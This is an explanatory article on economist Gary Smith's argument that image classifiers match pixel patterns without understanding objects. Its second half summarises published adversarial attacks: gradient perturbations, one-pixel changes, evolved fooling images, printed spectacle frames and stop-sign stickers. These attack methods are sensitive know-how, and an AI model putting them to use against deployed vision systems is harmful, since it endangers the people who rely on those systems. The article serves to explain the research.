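# Gary Smith on image-recognition failures and fooled neural networks

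## Smith's argument that image classifiers do not know what objects are

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "wagon" or "school bus". These programs sort holiday photographs and screen medical scans, but they sometimes badly mislabel pictures that give people no trouble. Gary Smith, an American economist, takes these mistakes as evidence that the programs match patterns of pixels to words and do not know what the things in the pictures are. He has made this argument since 2018, first in his book *The AI Delusion* and then in essays for general readers.

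Smith's background is in statistics. Born in 1945, he received his doctorate from Yale in 1971 and taught at Pomona College in California, where he is now an emeritus professor. Much of his research challenges striking statistical findings. One published study had claimed that famous people can postpone death until after their birthdays. Smith and Heather Royer, then his student, found that the study had grouped together all deaths in the birth month, including those before the birthday. Of the 26 people who died in their birth month, 13 died before their birthday, one on it and 12 after. Work like this made him a critic of data mining, the practice of searching large amounts of data for statistical patterns without first having a theory of what should be there. In *The AI Delusion*, Smith (2018) extended that criticism to artificial intelligence. He urged readers not to think computers infallible,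 not to trust "black boxes", programs whose workings the user cannot inspect, and to judge for themselves whether a statistical pattern makes sense.

### How an image classifier works

A programmer in the 1970s might have tried to recognise wagons by writing rules such as "look for a box with circles under it". MYCIN, a program from that decade that helped physicians choose antimicrobial drugs, used fixed rules. Modern systems instead learn patterns from data, as The India Forum (2025) explains. Their core is the neural network, a program that computes layers of weighted sums, using weights learned by training on examples.

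A picture enters the network as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has 50,176 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers. Each unit in the first layer (a "neuron") multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The neuron then applies a simple function to z, commonly one that turns negative values into zero. The results become the inputs of the next layer, and this repeats through every layer of the network, which can have anywhere from a few layers to more than a hundred.

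The last layer produces one score for each label on the list. The program usually converts these scores into confidences with a formula known as softmax:

confidence in label k = exp(sₖ) ÷ (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₘ))

Suppose the list has only three labels, and a picture scores 2.0 for "wagon", 1.0 for "car" and 0.1 for "pram". The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, so the confidences are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the program returns "wagon". Confidence here is a score between 0 and 1 that need not match how often the classifier is right. The three confidences must add up to 1, whatever the picture shows. The classifier will divide all of its confidence among wagon, car and pram even if the photograph shows a teapot, because its list has no entry for "none of these".

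Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. Each training picture comes with its correct label, and the training program measures the error on that picture, usually as the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. A confidence of 0.66 gives an error of about 0.42, and a confidence of 0.10 gives 2.30. A procedure called backpropagation then works back from the last layer to the first and calculates, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

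new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in weight)

If the example picture shows a wagon, the step tends to raise the score for "wagon" and lower the other two. Training then continues with the next picture.

Wolfram Research says its public classifier, ImageIdentify, can recognise about 10,000 common kinds of object, but not UFOs or abstract art. According to Business Insider's *This robot can recognize what's going on in photos ... sort of*, the network was trained on tens of millions of labelled images.

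Smith's argument focuses on the fact that an image classifier uses names as labels without their meanings. Nobody gives the network the information that a wagon has wheels or that children ride in it. The word "wagon" is a position in a list, and if the programmers swapped the names "wagon" and "teapot" throughout the training data, the arithmetic would be the same.

### Wagons, trees and school buses

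Smith returns more than once to the child's wagon. In Mind Matters' *Artificial Unintelligence*, his evidence is that computer programs failed to recognise a rudimentary drawing of one. (Mind Matters is a news and opinion site tied to the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, where Smith is a senior fellow. The centre champions the idea that human beings are exceptional, so the site has a side in this dispute, though that has no bearing on whether a program got a drawing wrong.)

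Smith explains the failure with an idea from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that analogy drives thought and that people can pick out the most salient features of whatever they see, hear or read, its "skeletal essence". In *A Review of Mental Leaps*, Hofstadter called this skill "gist extraction" and described it as the key to all intelligence. A crude drawing tests for it by removing the colour, material, shading and background that make one photograph of a wagon differ from another, leaving little besides the structure. A person who understands that structure can still recognise the wagon, but a program that relies on the missing details will struggle.

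However, a test with one drawing cannot yield an error rate, and line drawings are quite unlike the photographs on which the classifier was mostly trained. Hofstadter is also now an awkward ally for Smith. In remarks reproduced as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he recalled having thought that machines would take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind, and said he had never imagined computers as its rivals. Smith can still use Hofstadter's account of gist extraction, which may be right, but he can no longer rely on Hofstadter's old pessimism about machines.

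Smith gave a fuller version of the wagon argument in Mind Matters' *The AI Hype Machine Just Rolls On, Living on Exhaust* (2024). He writes that a program might train on thousands or millions of pictures of wagons, looking for pixel patterns to associate with the label. It still "might generate the wrong label" for a new wagon that is a different material or colour, photographed from a different angle, or partly hidden. Children, he argues, need to see only a few wagons to understand the basic design, a box with four wheels and a handle. If they see two wheels on one side, they expect two on the other. They know that bricks are easier to move in a wagon, even if they have never seen bricks in one, and that sitting in a wagon at the top of a hill could be exciting and dangerous.

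The machine half of that comparison is a thought experiment. Smith describes what a program might do but reports no trial. The half about children is more useful to his argument because it shows what he means by understanding. For him, understanding a wagon means knowing what it is in the real world, including its parts, its uses and what to expect of it. That definition also makes classifiers a difficult test case. A classifier can only return a label, so it cannot express an expectation about bricks or hidden wheels, even if something inside the network corresponds to one. A wrong label is therefore at best indirect evidence that the expectation is missing.

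Smith had made a similar argument earlier, about trees, in *Computers’ Stupidity Makes Them Dangerous* (Mind Matters, August 2019) and *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think* (Oxford University Press, December 2019). He writes that people who see a tree know that it is a tree. They may compare it with other trees, remember how some trees smell, or recall planting one and watching it grow. Squirrels climbing a trunk or birds leaving the branches are just what they would expect. A computer can check the spelling of "tree", count how often the word occurs in a story and retrieve the sentences that contain it. Smith likens the computer to Nigel Richards, who memorised the French Scrabble dictionary and twice won the French-language world championship without knowing what the words mean.

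In this passage, Smith credits the computer only with abilities involving the word "tree", not pictures of trees. He extends the point to images in the wagon essay. The tree passage also combines human knowledge about trees, such as expecting squirrels, with personal experience, such as remembering a smell or an afternoon spent planting. Smith's argument needs only the knowledge, since someone who had never been near a tree could still know what trees are.

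*The AI Delusion* contrasts image classifiers with human vision. A 2018 review of the book, Riding the Dragon's *Garbage in garbage out*, quotes Smith as writing that human intelligence "allows us to recognize cryptic language and distorted images". The philosopher Edward Feser, who reviewed the book for City Journal, reports two of the best-known image failures linked with it: software misidentified a man because he was wearing oddly coloured glasses, and labelled a series of black and yellow lines a school bus.

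Feser also relays an example from Smith about text that helps show how the two image errors are related. A program that searches stories for the word "betrayal" does roughly what a reader who understood betrayal would do, because the word and the theme often occur together. But it will miss a story of betrayal that never uses the word, and it will wrongly select a story that uses the word but isn't about betrayal. Smith compares calling this intelligence to saying that climbing a tree is flying, which gave Mind Matters' *If Computers Are Intelligent, Climbing a Tree Is Flying* (2019) its headline. The error with the man in the glasses is like missing the betrayal story, because the man is there but his usual appearance has changed. The error with the striped picture is like selecting the wrong story, because the picture has the usual surface features of a bus but doesn't show one.

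### The argument step by step

Put in order, the case in these texts runs as follows.

1. To know what an object is means to know its parts, its uses and what to expect of it.
2. Anyone who knows this will still recognise the object when its colour, material or viewpoint changes, and will not take a mere surface pattern for the object.
3. Image classifiers fail in both ways. They lose objects whose surface has changed, and they report objects where there is only a pattern.
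4. Training connects pixel patterns with labels and supplies no other knowledge of the world.
5. Therefore image classifiers match patterns and do not know what objects are.

Smith makes two arguments. The first, in steps 2 and 3, uses classifiers' mistakes as evidence that they do not know what objects are. Ordinary tests can check this argument, and it would lose its support if classifiers stopped making the mistakes. The second, in step 4, is based on how the programs work, and would still apply even if every label were correct. Smith does not separate the two, so it is hard to say what result would change his mind.

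The argument from mistakes depends on step 2, which is too strong. People who know what a wagon is will still misidentify one in fog or at a bad angle, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept. The inference works only if knowledge of the object would have prevented the programs' errors. That seems true of labeling bare stripes a bus, but not of missing a wagon half hidden behind a hedge.

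Step 4 is true of the network's input, but it does not establish what the network computes from that input. If detecting wheels helps to tell wagons from sledges, training can favor weights that respond to wheels because they reduce error. Only experiments can show whether this happens; describing neurons as weighted sums cannot settle it. Even reliable wheel detection would fall well short of knowing about bricks and hills, though it would be more than matching raw pixels to a word.

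Smith leaves more room for progress than some of his readers do. Feser concludes in his review, from the second argument, that no refinement of the software could help. Smith wrote in Mind Matters' *AI Is Still a Delusion* (2024) that computer systems are "currently unable" to tell coincidental patterns from causal ones. In the wagon essay, he says of programs that produce text that progress requires people to find ways for computers to truly understand words, which he thinks is still far off. These claims are about existing machines, so newer machines could provide evidence against them. Smith does not think they have so far, and he has made the same complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5, which he says could not label an illustration correctly.

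### From mislabelled pictures to data mining and misplaced trust

Smith treats image-recognition failures as one case of a more general problem, the inability of computers to tell meaningful patterns from coincidental ones. "How To Fool Facial Recognition", an item that Mind Matters files under his name, connects the two. Its subtitle says that changing a couple of pixels can stump a computer, and its summary then turns to big data, where meaningless patterns can fool people and computers alike, but a bigger computer can find more of them.

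His clearest demonstration of the problem uses random spending data rather than images. In the tree essay, he describes inventing 1,000 people, half of whom had supposedly suffered heart attacks, and using a random number generator to fill in what each had spent in 100 categories. The numbers were meaningless, but the people without heart attacks had "spent" more on small appliances and household paper products.

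A result like this is almost guaranteed. If a researcher tests 100 unrelated categories and takes notice of any difference that chance alone would produce one time in twenty, about five will pass on average, and the probability that none will is 0.95 to the power of 100, or roughly 0.6 per cent. Smith says a person would scoff at the idea that paper towels prevent heart attacks, while a computer would take the finding seriously because it "has no idea" what heart attacks or paper products are. People can use their knowledge of the world to filter out such findings. This connects the two halves of Smith's case, since a classifier lacks the same sort of knowledge about school buses that a data-mining program lacks about heart attacks.

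In a recent essay on language models, which Mind Matters lists as "The Core Problem with Large Language Models", Smith claims that as data accumulates "the probability of useful patterns approaches zero". The arithmetic behind this is easy to reconstruct. If there are ten real relationships and the search finds them all, using the same one-in-twenty standard, 100 variables will also produce four or five flukes, so about two thirds of the discoveries are real. With 10,000 variables, there will be some 500 flukes, and only 2 per cent of the discoveries will be real. This assumes that the number of real relationships stays fixed as the variables multiply, and that nobody checks the discoveries against fresh data.

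That second condition matters a great deal for images. Checking a new set of 1,000 random people would almost certainly have eliminated the paper-products pattern, without any understanding of paper or hearts. Developers of image classifiers routinely make the equivalent check by testing their programs on pictures they held back from training. A classifier that does well on those pictures has found patterns that recur in new photographs, so its mistakes are unlikely to come purely from flukes like those in Smith's random numbers. For example, black and yellow are a dependable sign of an American school bus, even though the colours aren't what makes something a school bus. "Coincidental" is the wrong word for such a pattern, and Smith's distinction between correlation and causation describes it better.

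He takes that second formulation from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who has dismissed much of modern AI as "curve fitting". Smith gives the example of a program for assessing job applicants. It found that several good programmers in its database often visited a particular Japanese manga site, so it rated visitors to the site as likely to be good programmers. The company's chief scientist conceded that the relationship was obviously not causal but argued that a strong correlation was still useful. She also considered it a strength that the program kept changing the variables it relied on as correlations came and went. Smith saw this as a weakness, because causal relationships would have persisted.

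Smith does not object to pattern recognition itself. In his 2020 essay *Phantom patterns*, he credits the success of the human species partly to its skill at spotting useful patterns, such as the fact that elephants can lead the way to water. People also fall for meaningless patterns, which he and the statistician Jay Cordes examined in *The Phantom Pattern Problem* (2020). His next book on the theme, *Distrust* (2023), extended the concern to science, which he thinks is being undermined by its own tools, according to Mind Matters' *Gary Smith’s New Book Reviewed in Washington Post* (2023). He wants someone who knows what the variables stand for to look at a pattern before anyone acts on it.

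Smith therefore warns repeatedly that the real danger is that "we think computers are smarter than us" and so let them make decisions they should not make. His examples in *The AI Delusion* include programs that judged loan applicants by how they used their smartphones, set car insurance rates by the words in people's Facebook posts, and predicted criminal behaviour by methods that outsiders could not examine. In the tree essay he adds an online retailer that tested several background colours for its web pages in nearly 100 countries. With so many tests, some colour was bound to do well somewhere by chance. Teal did best in Britain, so the company switched its British page from blue to teal, and sales fell.

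Compared with these, a mislabelled picture is fairly harmless, because anyone who looks at the stripes can see that there is no bus. A loan applicant rejected by a program has no similar way to spot a mistake.

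## The experiments in which image classifiers were fooled

Most of the mislabelled pictures in this debate come from experiments designed to produce them. The two in Feser's City Journal review, the striped "school bus" and the man in oddly coloured glasses, match experiments from 2014 and 2016. A Mind Matters item on facial recognition, filed under Smith's name, alludes to a third line of work, in which researchers change only a pixel or so. The other experiments below are relevant to Smith's claim but are not among his known examples, and several appeared too late to be included in his book, which he published in August 2018.

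### Small changes to the pixels

In 2013, a group that included researchers at Google and New York University looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network return a wrong label of their choosing. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as the first attack on deep image classifiers. The group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, stated the task as follows. Given a picture x and a wrong label l, find the change r that will

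minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f is the classifier and ‖r‖ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the group used a standard optimisation routine to reduce both the size of the change and the network's error relative to the wrong label. They called the results adversarial examples. The term now covers any input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while people still see the original object.

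Szegedy and colleagues could make every network they tried mislabel every picture they tried by changing the picture slightly. One of the networks was AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in which a computer stores brightness. The paper prints a random selection of the altered pictures. They look unchanged, but AlexNet labelled every one "ostrich".

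Random noise reduces accuracy far less than carefully chosen distortions do. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, chosen distortions of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. When random noise more than ten times as strong was added, people could hardly read the digits, but the network still got 51 per cent of them right.

The group also trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST data and tested one network's adversarial examples on another. At their minimum size, the distortions produced an error rate of only 5.9 per cent on the second network. When the researchers enlarged them to 0.1, the rate rose to 43 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for random noise of the same size. The weakness therefore wasn't limited to one network or one set of training pictures.

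A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The loss is the training error, and its gradient shows how much that error would change if a given input value rose slightly. Backpropagation can calculate this for pixels as well as for weights. The sign function keeps only the direction of the change, +1 or −1, and ε sets how far every value moves. In the paper's example, the network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After a step with ε = 0.007, the photograph looked the same, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

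A toy case shows how such small changes add up. Take a linear model, which computes just one weighted sum for each label, and give it a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the weights for "pram" have a mean absolute size of 0.01. An attacker who wants a higher score for "pram" adds 0.007 to every input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.007 from every input with a negative one. All the changes now push the score the same way:

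change in score = 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5

No input has moved by more than 0.007. The sum does not account for inputs already at 0 or 1, which may have no room to move. In the earlier example with three labels, such a shift in the score would raise the confidence in "pram" from 0.10 to more than 0.999. If the attacker had picked plus or minus at random for each input, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and with weights all of size 0.01 the score would typically have shifted by about 0.03.

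The panda is a single picture, and the paper's error rates come from simpler images. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one type of network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Changing pixels by a quarter of the range from black to white is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, a smaller ε caused an error rate of 87 per cent. For ImageNet, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent for the same method.

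Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network on altered digits along with ordinary ones. Its error rate on new altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, though it was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. They also concluded, much as Smith did in his book four years later, that classifiers with excellent results on ordinary test pictures "are not learning the true underlying concepts".

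### One pixel

Whereas the gradient method changes every pixel a little, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed a single pixel by as much as they liked. Their program began with 400 candidate changes, each specifying a position and a colour. It combined candidates to make new ones, kept whichever misled the network more, and repeated this for up to 100 rounds. It needed only the network's confidence scores, not its weights.

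An early news report, quoted in ArnoldIT's *Great Moments in Image Recognition* (2017), said that changing one pixel had produced a wrong label in about 74 per cent of test images. The final version of the paper gives an average of 68.36 per cent for small pictures and 16.04 per cent for larger ones. The 68.36 per cent figure needs care because the small pictures, 32 pixels square, came from a version of CIFAR-10 that contained blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged images, and the researchers included pictures that the networks already got wrong. In a second test, they used only pictures from the original CIFAR-10 that the networks had labelled correctly, and the success rates fell by half or more.

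| Network | Damaged set, best pixel found | Damaged set, random pixels | Original set, best pixel found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All convolution network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

For the random column, the researchers tried 100 random pixels in random colours on each picture. On the damaged set, this crude method fooled one of the networks almost half the time. Much of the headline rate therefore comes from pictures that the network already misclassified or came close to misclassifying.

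The 16.04 per cent figure comes from a test of AlexNet on 150 ImageNet photographs, which the researchers resized to 227 pixels square. Changing one pixel made AlexNet mislabel about 24 of them, and its average confidence in the wrong label was only 23 per cent. The wrong label was often similar to the right one. On the small pictures, changing "cat" to "dog" was much easier than changing it to "car". One pixel can change a label, but in these tests it usually didn't when the picture was large or the network had labelled it correctly to begin with.

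### School buses made of stripes

A fooling image looks meaningless or abstract to people, but a classifier labels it as an object with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced thousands of them for AlexNet by a process modelled on evolution. Their program kept the highest-scoring picture found so far for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. At each step it made random changes to one of these pictures and ran AlexNet on the result. The new picture replaced the stored one for any label on which it scored higher.

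The researchers tried two ways of building the pictures. In the first, the program altered pixels independently, which produced something like television static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59 per cent, although for 45 labels the program found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. In the second, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. These pictures reached a median confidence of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

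Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s in These Simple Pictures* (2015) reports that the network labelled a picture of black and yellow stripes a school bus with more than 99 per cent confidence. The article acknowledges that a school bus can look like alternating yellow and black bands to someone who squints. Other pictures had similar clues, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, or blue and orange for a starfish in water. The program did not need to draw the rest of the object, because features that set one label apart from the other 999 were enough.

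AlexNet had to divide its confidence among 1,000 labels, and Nguyen and colleagues had considered it possible that the network would spread it thinly over all of them. They had hoped that evolution would produce recognisable pictures. When they erased some of the repeated elements from a picture, AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. They took this as a sign that the network had learned small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects.

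Some fooling images also worked on a network with a different design: AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. Retraining had mixed results. When the researchers added 9,000 fooling images to the ImageNet training data under a new label, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The retrained network also put the new label on 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of formula, so it had partly learned to spot the drawing method. With handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference.

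### Printed glasses and a stickered stop sign

All of these attacks fed altered files directly to a program. Clune told the Slate reporter that facial recognition used the same technology and was "susceptible to the exact same problem". In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues showed this with real objects in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They printed coloured patterns on spectacle frames and photographed people wearing them. A face-recognition network identified one male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88 per cent of his photographs. The success rate depended heavily on who was posing as whom, and was only about 16 per cent for some pairs.

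This experiment best fits the man in Feser's review, who was misidentified "merely because he's wearing oddly colored glasses". That wording omits the important fact that the glasses had to be made specifically to fool the network. The researchers knew the network's design and all its weights, and they used its gradients to compute the pattern on the frames.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier then gave it their chosen speed-limit label in 100 per cent of the laboratory photographs and 84.8 per cent of the video frames taken from a moving car. The researchers optimised the stickers over a range of viewing conditions so that they would work from many distances and angles. They too had full access to the classifier's weights.

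That classifier only had to name a sign. A car also needs a detector, a program that finds the sign within the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not fool such programs. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites that result as a limit on the stop-sign attack, and adds that anyone who inspects an altered object can see that something is on it. An article reposted by Portside begins with a car accelerating past a stickered stop sign into a busy junction, then says that no such accident had happened.

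### Texture and shape

Nguyen and colleagues had inferred from their striped images that networks neglect overall structure. Later researchers tested this by giving objects the surface of something else. In 2018 Nicholas Baker and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed forty such pictures to the network VGG-19, including a teapot with the dimpled surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice was correct for only five, and it labelled the teapot a golf ball. The networks also did badly when the group tested them on outline drawings. The outline test is a more systematic version of Smith's test with the drawing of a wagon, though the same caveat about line drawings applies.

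*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, measured the classifiers' preference for texture over shape. Its best-known picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, labelled it "Indian elephant". The researchers made many such pictures and counted how often the answers matched the shape or the texture. When they matched one of the two, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent for ResNet-50. The human figures are unusually reliable because the experiments as a whole collected about 49,000 trials from 97 observers.

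Geirhos and colleagues also retrained the network on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of various paintings, so that surface pattern no longer indicated what the object was. The same design then labelled objects by shape in about 81 per cent of cases. A network can therefore acquire or avoid texture bias, the tendency to label an object by its surface pattern, depending on the pictures it learns from.

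Networks that can follow an outline may still miss how its parts are arranged. Baker and James Elder of York University in Toronto tested this in 2022 with animal silhouettes that had no surface pattern. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the top half from left to right and rejoined the halves. The resulting "Frankensteins" have nearly all the right local curves, but a bear's head now faces its tail. People recognised them much less often than the intact silhouettes, whereas the networks did about equally well on both, which suggests that the networks were not relying on the overall arrangement. Mind Matters' *One Way Human Vision Is Better Than a Machine's* reports Elder's warning that such differences could be dangerous in practical uses such as traffic-video systems.

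### Cows on beaches

A classifier can also label an object correctly by relying on the background. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) illustrate this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* with photographs of cows. Programs found and labelled the cows correctly in an alpine pasture, but missed or mislabelled them on a beach or among waves.

The cow examples are illustrations and give no error rate. Beery and colleagues ran a controlled test using images from twenty camera traps, which photograph wildlife automatically when triggered by heat or movement. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. Researchers can therefore train a program on images from some cameras and test it on images from others, with location as the main difference. Programs that did well at familiar locations did noticeably worse at new ones.

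Background is one difficulty in these pictures, but *WildIng* (2026) points out that many are also dark or blurred, or show animals half hidden by plants or pressed up against the lens. People would struggle with some of them too. But these problems occur at both familiar and new locations, so on their own they don't explain the gap.

Kai Xiao and colleagues separated object from background more directly in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. Classifiers could often predict the correct label from the background alone. When the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, classifiers mislabelled up to 87.5 per cent of pictures whose objects they could otherwise recognise. More accurate classifiers tended to depend less on the background.

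### Deliberate attacks and ordinary failures

The researchers who altered pixels, evolved stripes and printed spectacle frames were all looking for something a particular classifier would get wrong, and they kept the attempts that worked. The camera-trap classifier made its mistakes on pictures of passing animals that nobody had selected or altered to fool it.

A successful attack proves that the classifier mislabels at least one picture. The classifier's labels must therefore depend on something that people's labels do not, and someone with a motive could exploit the difference. But an attack does not show how often the classifier fails on pictures that nobody has tampered with. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare in ordinary data and yet lie close to virtually every picture, much as there are rational numbers close to any number. If so, a classifier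 could be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still be easy to attack.

Some experiments fall in between. Geirhos and colleagues' cat with elephant skin is an artificial image, but they did not adjust it until ResNet-50 failed. Xiao and colleagues used ordinary backgrounds, but their figure of 87.5 per cent comes from choosing the worst background for each object. Anh Nguyen, who had worked on the fooling images, later rotated digital models of familiar objects with another team. He told Gizmodo that a fire truck needs to turn only "a little bit" before a network labels it a school bus with near certainty. The researchers again searched for poses that the network would get wrong, but a real fire truck could end up in such a pose after an accident.

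Smith's wagon essay predicts ordinary failures, but the stripes and the glasses are deliberate attacks, so they cannot show how often a classifier would miss a real wagon. They are better evidence for his other charge, that a program may report an object where there is only a pattern, because one clear case proves that this can happen. The cows and the rotated fire truck would have supported the wagon prediction better, because nobody disguised the object in those pictures and only its surroundings or its pose had changed.

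## What the failures show, and the competing explanations

A classifier that labels bare stripes a school bus has made a mistake that a child would not. This shows that the classifier doesn't know what a school bus is only if a program that did know would rarely make the same mistake.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose someone is undecided, and gives a 50 per cent chance that a program lacks the concept of a bus. Suppose also that programs without the concept make such mistakes 90 per cent of the time, and programs with it 30 per cent of the time. Seeing the mistake then raises the chance that the concept is missing to 75 per cent:

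(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If programs with the concept made the mistake 80 per cent of the time, seeing the mistake would raise the chance that a program lacks the concept only to 53 per cent. Smith's inference depends on programs with the concept rarely making the mistake, but several rival explanations of the failures give reason to think they make it more often.

### A difference in kind

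Edward Feser draws the most sweeping conclusion in his City Journal review of *The AI Delusion*. He compares a computer to a slide rule, which does not understand the numbers on its surface; the person using it does the calculating. Likewise, he argues, only designers and users understand the symbols that a computer processes. On his account, image software registers statistically common elements in arrangements of pixels but never sees anything as a face, whereas a person sees a face without making out any pixels. He therefore thinks that better software "would miss the point", because the errors show that the program is not doing the same kind of thing as a person perceiving an object.

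The slide rule is a good example of correct answers without understanding, and a classifier with a perfect score might be another, but this argument doesn't need the errors. Feser says both that the errors demonstrate the difference and that removing them would change nothing. These claims are in tension, because if being fooled is evidence for Smith's conclusion, not being fooled must be at least weak evidence against it. With the numbers above, if a program did not make the mistake, the chance that it lacks the concept would fall from 50 to 12.5 per cent. Feser can avoid this problem by relying on the slide rule alone, but he then needs a further premise that pictures of stripes cannot establish, namely that no arrangement of symbol processing could ever amount to understanding.

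The word "never" is also Feser's. He ends by crediting Smith with showing that machines "will always remain infinitely dumber" than people. Smith's own one-line summary of the book, in his 2024 essay for Mind Matters, is about the danger "today". He also limits his claim about coincidence and cause to the present with the words "currently unable", though he complains that the core problem "remains". Smith is claiming that machines do not understand yet, and he sees little sign of progress. Even Feser attaches a condition at the start of his review, saying that AI will never produce actual intelligence so long as the field keeps its basic assumptions.

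### A fault in current designs

Two prominent critics of AI agree with Smith that neural networks lack understanding but think machines could have it. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited the striped school bus as one reason not to trust neural networks fully. Like Smith, he also complained that they cannot by themselves tell causation from correlation. He proposed keeping neural networks but combining them with symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules and variables like those in ordinary computer programs, and building in more structure before training.

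Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who did her doctorate under Hofstadter, describes one example in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). Her student Will Landecker trained a network to separate photographs with animals from photographs without them. The network did well, but Landecker found that it relied partly on blurred backgrounds, which are common in animal photographs because photographers focus on the animal. Mitchell thinks that understanding draws on the intuitive knowledge of objects, living things and other people that children acquire early, and on the ability to form abstractions and analogies. She considers giving machines these abilities an unsolved research problem.

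This position fits the texture experiments better than Feser's does. Retraining on repainted pictures made a network rely more on shape than texture, which would be odd if its reliance on texture came from the nature of computation. More recent work on robustness gives the position mixed support. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, cite studies in which networks became harder to attack when they learned several tasks at once, represented depth and separate objects, or had feedback connections like those in the brain. Critics of present designs might recommend such changes. But the paper also cites studies in which the same designs improved simply by training on more data, which Marcus's diagnosis gives less reason to expect.

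### Patterns that people cannot see

Another explanation is that the networks have learned something true. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that tiny perturbations work because networks use faint patterns that really do predict the correct label. They treated a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two labels, y = +1 for "cat" and y = −1 for "dog", they defined:

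useful feature: the average of y · f(x) is above zero

robust feature: the average of y · f(x + δ) stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each picture

A non-robust feature is useful by the first definition but not by the second. As a toy example, suppose that 10,000 scattered pixels are on average 0.01 brighter than a reference value in cat pictures and 0.01 darker in dog pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pixel varies randomly from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so no single pixel is any help and nobody would notice the pattern. But the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.3 ÷ √10,000 = 0.003, so it separates cats from dogs more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who darkens each of these pixels by 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps, turns the evidence for "cat" into equally strong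 evidence for "dog".

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on ordinary photographs.
2. They took a training photograph, say of a dog, and picked a new label for it, say "cat".
3. They perturbed the photograph slightly until the network labelled it "cat", although people would still see a dog.
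4. They stored the altered photograph under the label "cat" and did the same with the rest of the training set.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version they picked each new label at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for example, became "cat". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs. The second collection is a restricted version of ImageNet.

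| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

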